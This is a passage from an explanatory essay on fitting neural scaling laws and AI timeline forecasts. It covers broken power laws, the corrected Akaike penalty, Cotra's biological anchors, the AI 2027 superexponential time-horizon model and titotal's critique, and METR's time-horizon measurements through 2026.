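Here y is the error and x is the quantity being increased, such as the amount of data. Each break adds another factor in brackets and three constants, which set where the bend is (d), how sharp it is (f) and how much the slope changes (c). With n breaks the equation has 3 + 3n free parameters, and with enough breaks it could follow any smooth curve, so von Neumann's warning applies to this scaling law more than to any other.

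Caballero and colleagues acknowledged that a good fit did not show whether the form would extrapolate. They mostly used a single break and tested the form on held-out larger runs, where it predicted better than simpler forms. It can also describe curves that the simpler forms cannot, such as double descent.

In their experiment with four-digit addition, the network's error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. The equation predicted the rest of the curve only if the fitted data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, it needed data up to 415 examples. Data from before a bend don't show where the bend will be, so the constants that describe it are useless for prediction until the data nearly reach it.

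Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe a related failure. If the last fitted stretch of a broken power law slopes upwards, the equation predicts that the error will keep rising forever, although in most known cases it eventually falls again. To correct this, they train a network on artificial curves that do turn down, which adds knowledge that the data being fitted do not contain. The network outputs a range of predictions instead of a single line.

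A scaling law with a break in it can fit well enough to justify its extra parameters. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven amounts of data from 2,500 to 160,000 materials. They compared four functional forms using the corrected Akaike criterion, which adds 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to a measure of misfit, where k is the number of fitted constants and n the number of data points. With seven points, the penalty is 7 for two constants, 14 for three and 28 for four. A broken power law still scored best for the effect of data. Its exponent rose from about 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42 somewhere between 27,000 and 52,000 materials, so a simple power law fitted to the smaller data sets would have badly underestimated the value of collecting more.

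*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to the broken power law that takes several inputs at once, such as network size, data and training steps. The paper compares the full form with three simplified versions. Given unlimited breaks, all four can approximate any continuous curve, so they are equally able to fit von Neumann's elephant. Yet the full form extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On one set of language-model runs, its error was 0.008, compared with 0.015 to 0.020 for the simplified versions and 0.062 for the seven-parameter adjustment of Chinchilla.

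Caballero and colleagues credit the constraints they built in, for example that error levels off at a limit when one resource runs short. This is good evidence that what a form rules out matters more than how many constants it has. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the forms are equally flexible only with infinitely many breaks, and the fitted versions had finitely many. Caballero and colleagues also learned some of the constraints from earlier scaling data, so the constraints were not fully independent of the kind of curve they were used to predict.

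### When the training methods change

Each of these laws describes one way of training. Bryant and Liu say that their constants hold only for a fixed type of network, source of data and training procedure. An improvement in any of these can make the old constants wrong. If a new method made each token as useful as four were before, the original law would still predict a loss of 1.94 for a network the size of Chinchilla, when the true figure would be 1.88. Testing the law on held-out old runs would not reveal the error, since they all used the old method.

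OpenAI's recent record suggests how large such changes may be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from OpenAI's own software, measured before the later training that turns the models into assistants. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a power law with fixed constants, the decline would be expected to slow, because each further reduction in loss takes more resources than the last. Without better methods, only a sharp increase in resources could produce such an acceleration.

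The loss curve plots dates, however, and does not show the network size or amount of data that a scaling law needs. Readers therefore cannot tell from it whether the old constants failed or OpenAI began to train much larger models. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks both happened. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once.

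The bend comes from fitting two straight lines that meet at a kink, which takes four free parameters: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the kink. The fit uses at most 13 models, few of them recent. A sevenfold change of slope is too large to dismiss as noise for that reason alone, but the fit is little help in predicting what comes next. The steep part should flatten if OpenAI was catching up and has now done so, but it may continue if better methods keep arriving.

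Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss to set limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan considers loss a good forecast of a model's strength after pretraining, but it leaves out what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its finished models kept improving.

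## AI timeline forecasts and the charge of too many parameters, 2020 to 2026

A scaling law predicts a network's loss, but it doesn't give the year in which AI will be able to do a particular job. To get a date, forecasters also have to make assumptions about spending, research and the difficulty of the job. These assumptions add free parameters, which forecasters often set by judgement.

### Biological anchors

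In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a report, known as "biological anchors", forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Cotra guessed how much computation training such a system would take, using a weighted average of "anchors" such as the computing power of the human brain, then estimated when developers would have that much. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

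A forecaster can tune inputs like these, knowingly or not, until they give a date that already seemed reasonable. The blogger nostalgebraist also complained that the elaborate model depended on only one or two parameters and that many of its values were rough guesses. Scott Alexander replies, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), that the model was still useful because it turned its assumptions into a date. He finds that most of those assumptions have held up.

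Cotra's main error was in estimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, relying mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and admitted having spent the least time on this part. The real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, Cotra forecast that effective computing power (the amount of computation, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that the model required growth of about twelve orders of magnitude to reach AGI, which takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. By contrast, a tenfold error in the computation AGI needs shifts the date by at most two years.

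When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. So nostalgebraist was right that one parameter could decide the result. But other people could measure that parameter separately, unlike the cut-offs in Dyson's calculation, so they could find and correct the error.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Later forecasters had data on what AI systems could do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which has two free parameters, the starting level and the doubling time.

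In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supporting model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to the threshold for a superhuman coder, which Nikola Jurkovic set at 1.5 months and Eli Lifland at 10 years. They gave almost half the weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

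They published no equation for this curve, so titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived one in June 2025. The name is the pseudonym of a computational physicist. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let T₀ be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shortens. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on.
2. The first n doublings together take t = T₀(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)/α.
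3. Solving for n gives n = ln(1 − αt/T₀)/ln(1 − α).
4. After n doublings the horizon is H₀ · 2ⁿ, where H₀ is its starting value.

The result is

H(t) = H₀(1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1 − α))

*AI 2027* sets H₀ to 15 minutes, T₀ to 4.5 months and α to 0.1, which makes the exponent −6.58. The table compares this curve with two exponentials that start from the same point.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.5 months | First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter |
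|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 2.7 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 8.8 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 22 hours | 256 hours | infinite |

The last two columns differ by about a fifth after one year, too little for METR's measurements to detect, and by a factor of about 155 after three years. The difference comes entirely from α, yet Jurkovic and Lifland had fixed α at exactly 0.1 in every superexponential run of the simulation.

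The curve becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months here. This need not disqualify the curve, since the model stops using it at the threshold, as titotal concedes. But T₀/α does not include the starting horizon, H₀, so the curve becomes infinite on the same date however weak AI is at the start. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035.

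AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it also means that two of the model's parameters constrain each other, and the original model let users change one without the other.

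### Eleven data points

METR's graph gave titotal 11 data points. The *AI 2027* model combines a curve with the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. Its simpler version has six parameters: the starting horizon, the first doubling time, α, the threshold, and the research speed-up at the beginning and at the end. Allowances for cost, delays before release and computing power bring the total to nine. The more complex version, which the forecasters preferred, adds about five.

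METR's data could not determine the forecast even when the model had only three parameters. titotal fitted the superexponential curve to the data and got a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling time of 0.39 years and an α of 0.084. A second three-parameter curve, in which growth speeds up more gently, fitted about equally well. The first curve predicts an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the second predicts a horizon of a few months.

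The corrected Akaike criterion, which Großmann and colleagues used to compare scaling laws, shows how heavily statisticians would penalise the larger models. Part of its penalty is a correction for small samples:

2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

As before, n is the number of data points and k is the number of fitted parameters, which here includes one for the size of the noise. With 11 data points, the correction is 3.4 for a two-parameter curve, 6.7 for a three-parameter curve and 37.3 for a six-parameter curve. For a nine-parameter curve, the denominator is zero and the correction is undefined. To score as well as a three-parameter curve, a six-parameter curve would need a sum of squared misses about 1/28 as large.

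This calculation assumes parameters fitted to the 11 points, but Jurkovic and Lifland set most of theirs by judgement. titotal also complained that the median *AI 2027* curves matched past data poorly, whereas an overfitted curve would follow it too closely. The alleged fault is therefore unconstrained choice more than statistical overfitting. The four cut-offs, by contrast, were chosen to match Fermi's data.

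The complex version begins by estimating when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks. The forecasters estimated that the best human would score 1.5. They extrapolated past AI scores with an S-shaped curve and assumed that it would level off at 2.0. They reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but titotal points out that every ceiling in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. However, the simulation did not use the date from this fit. Each forecaster entered a separate estimate, which Lifland described as "informed" by the fit.

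To show how much freedom remained, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about growth | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster rate of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
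| Gently accelerating curve with three parameters | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-shaped curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first and third curves fit only if one finds a reason to ignore the earliest points.

### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project accepted that many curves fit the data. Its main defence was that people have to rely on some view of AI timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to guess how long lawyers will have work. Without a model, people have only their intuition, and the group thinks that combining the two is better.

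It also acknowledged several errors. With Lifland's parameters, the simpler version's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after correction of all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. One bug in how the code calculated the research speed-up accounted for nine months of the median's shift.

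This correction nearly doubled the time from the model's publication to the median date, so the original date deserved little confidence. But critics could find the bug only because the group had published its code, and they could not have checked a forecast based on intuition in the same way.

The group continued to defend superexponential growth with conceptual arguments that depended little on the 11 data points. It argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth cannot reach in a finite time. It also argued that long tasks repeatedly use the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress in those skills should make later doublings easier. titotal doubts both arguments, because a literally infinite horizon seems unreasonable and because long tasks may be especially hard for AI, which has far fewer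 examples and tutorials to learn them from.

Even if the first argument is right, growth could stay exponential for years before becoming faster than exponential, and the argument gives no value for α. Lifland tried to estimate α by guessing how much easier later doublings would be, without first working out what the guesses implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave an α of about 0.07, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.3. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the formula reaches infinity after 64 months with the lower α and after 15 months with the higher one.

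The group's next model, released in December 2025, kept the same type of curve with a median α of 0.08, partly because a value of 0.3 matched the past badly. Like the original, according to the group, it ties the doublings to effective computing power instead of the calendar. In January, METR (2026) called the model "highly sensitive" to how superexponential growth will be, about which there is little data.

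### Later data and rival curves

The shape of the curve remained uncertain even with more data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, treats AI models like students taking an exam and lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Four growth shapes fit the data about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each shape reaches two 50% time horizons. The longer horizon, 125 years, is a threshold associated with the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated coding.

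| Growth shape | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | 3 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the analyst's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. A METR commenter suggested that including models going back to 2019 would narrow the choice of curve, but after refitting with all of them, the four curve shapes were just as hard to tell apart.

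Held-out data can sometimes distinguish between curves that fit the past equally well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of four records of AI progress, used them to predict the later part, and repeated the test with longer early parts. On three of the records, including METR's time horizons, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and one for all other models. (For time horizons, the lines are straight on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth.) The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

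This form has four parameters, two more than a single line, and the extra two were justified. The split also matches a known change in how companies train models. Still, Epoch AI presumably knew about the speed-up when it chose the candidates, and a forecaster in early 2024 could not have fitted the second line because there were no reasoning models yet. Several accelerating curves did almost as well as the best form on each record, so the test did not rule them out.

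Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's measurements, leaving aside any feedback from AI speeding up its own research. Hilton also rejects the argument for such a fit based on general planning skills, and has suggested why growth would naturally be exponential. A longer task has more parts, so its hardest part is likely to be harder. Task length then works like a chess rating on an exponential scale, so if AI's rating rises steadily, its time horizon grows exponentially. An AI Futures Project forecaster replied that the existing data hardly distinguish the two hypotheses. Their dispute is therefore mostly about planning skills, and a better fit to the same data would not resolve it.

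To find each AI's time horizon, METR fits a curve of success rate against task length, with a separate slope for each AI. In March 2026 METR compared this method with alternatives by holding out whole families of tasks and testing each method's predictions on them. A version with fewer parameters, in which all the AIs share a single slope, predicted best, which suggests that the separate slopes were partly fitting noise.

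### A predicted plateau and a faster exponential

The opposite forecast, that progress would soon level off, was tested almost at once. On 5 February 2026, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a three-parameter sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of METR's 15 best models. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But they had fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, so the longest ones dominated the fit, while METR had fitted its exponential to their logarithms. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and offered the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

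A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's time horizons on either side of the inflection date were about 1.8 hours for OpenAI's o3 and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 2.3 hours for GPT-5, so the ceiling would be around four or five hours. Two weeks after Ge and colleagues' paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now puts at about 12 hours. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers this to 7 hours, still well above the ceiling. METR had warned that before growth visibly slows, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings when fitting a sigmoid. Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with separate sigmoids for basic and reasoning abilities. It stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then flattens, so Opus 4.6 came too early to test it.

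The original exponential has been too slow. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 4.3 hours by the time METR added Opus 4.6, compared with an estimate of 12 hours. In January, METR (2026) revised the doubling time to 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days from 2023 onward. The shorter doubling time predicts 6.5 hours, which is near the edge of the estimate's uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The comparison is rough because METR had also enlarged its set of tasks.

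METR cannot tell whether any model reached the 1.5-month time horizon that two of titotal's curves predicted for mid-2026. None of its about 230 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's newest evidence uses a different measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates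 from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4.

The choice of data also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. That is much harder to argue when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz considers the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

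If progress has doubled in speed, an exponential with a fixed doubling time is now the wrong form for a long-range forecast, at least for Anthropic. That does not show that an α of 0.1 is right, because a switch to a steeper exponential would look much the same over one year. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. That guess supports the part of the *AI 2027* model in which AI speeds up research, but not the assumption that each doubling is easier than the last. Outsiders cannot check the guess properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
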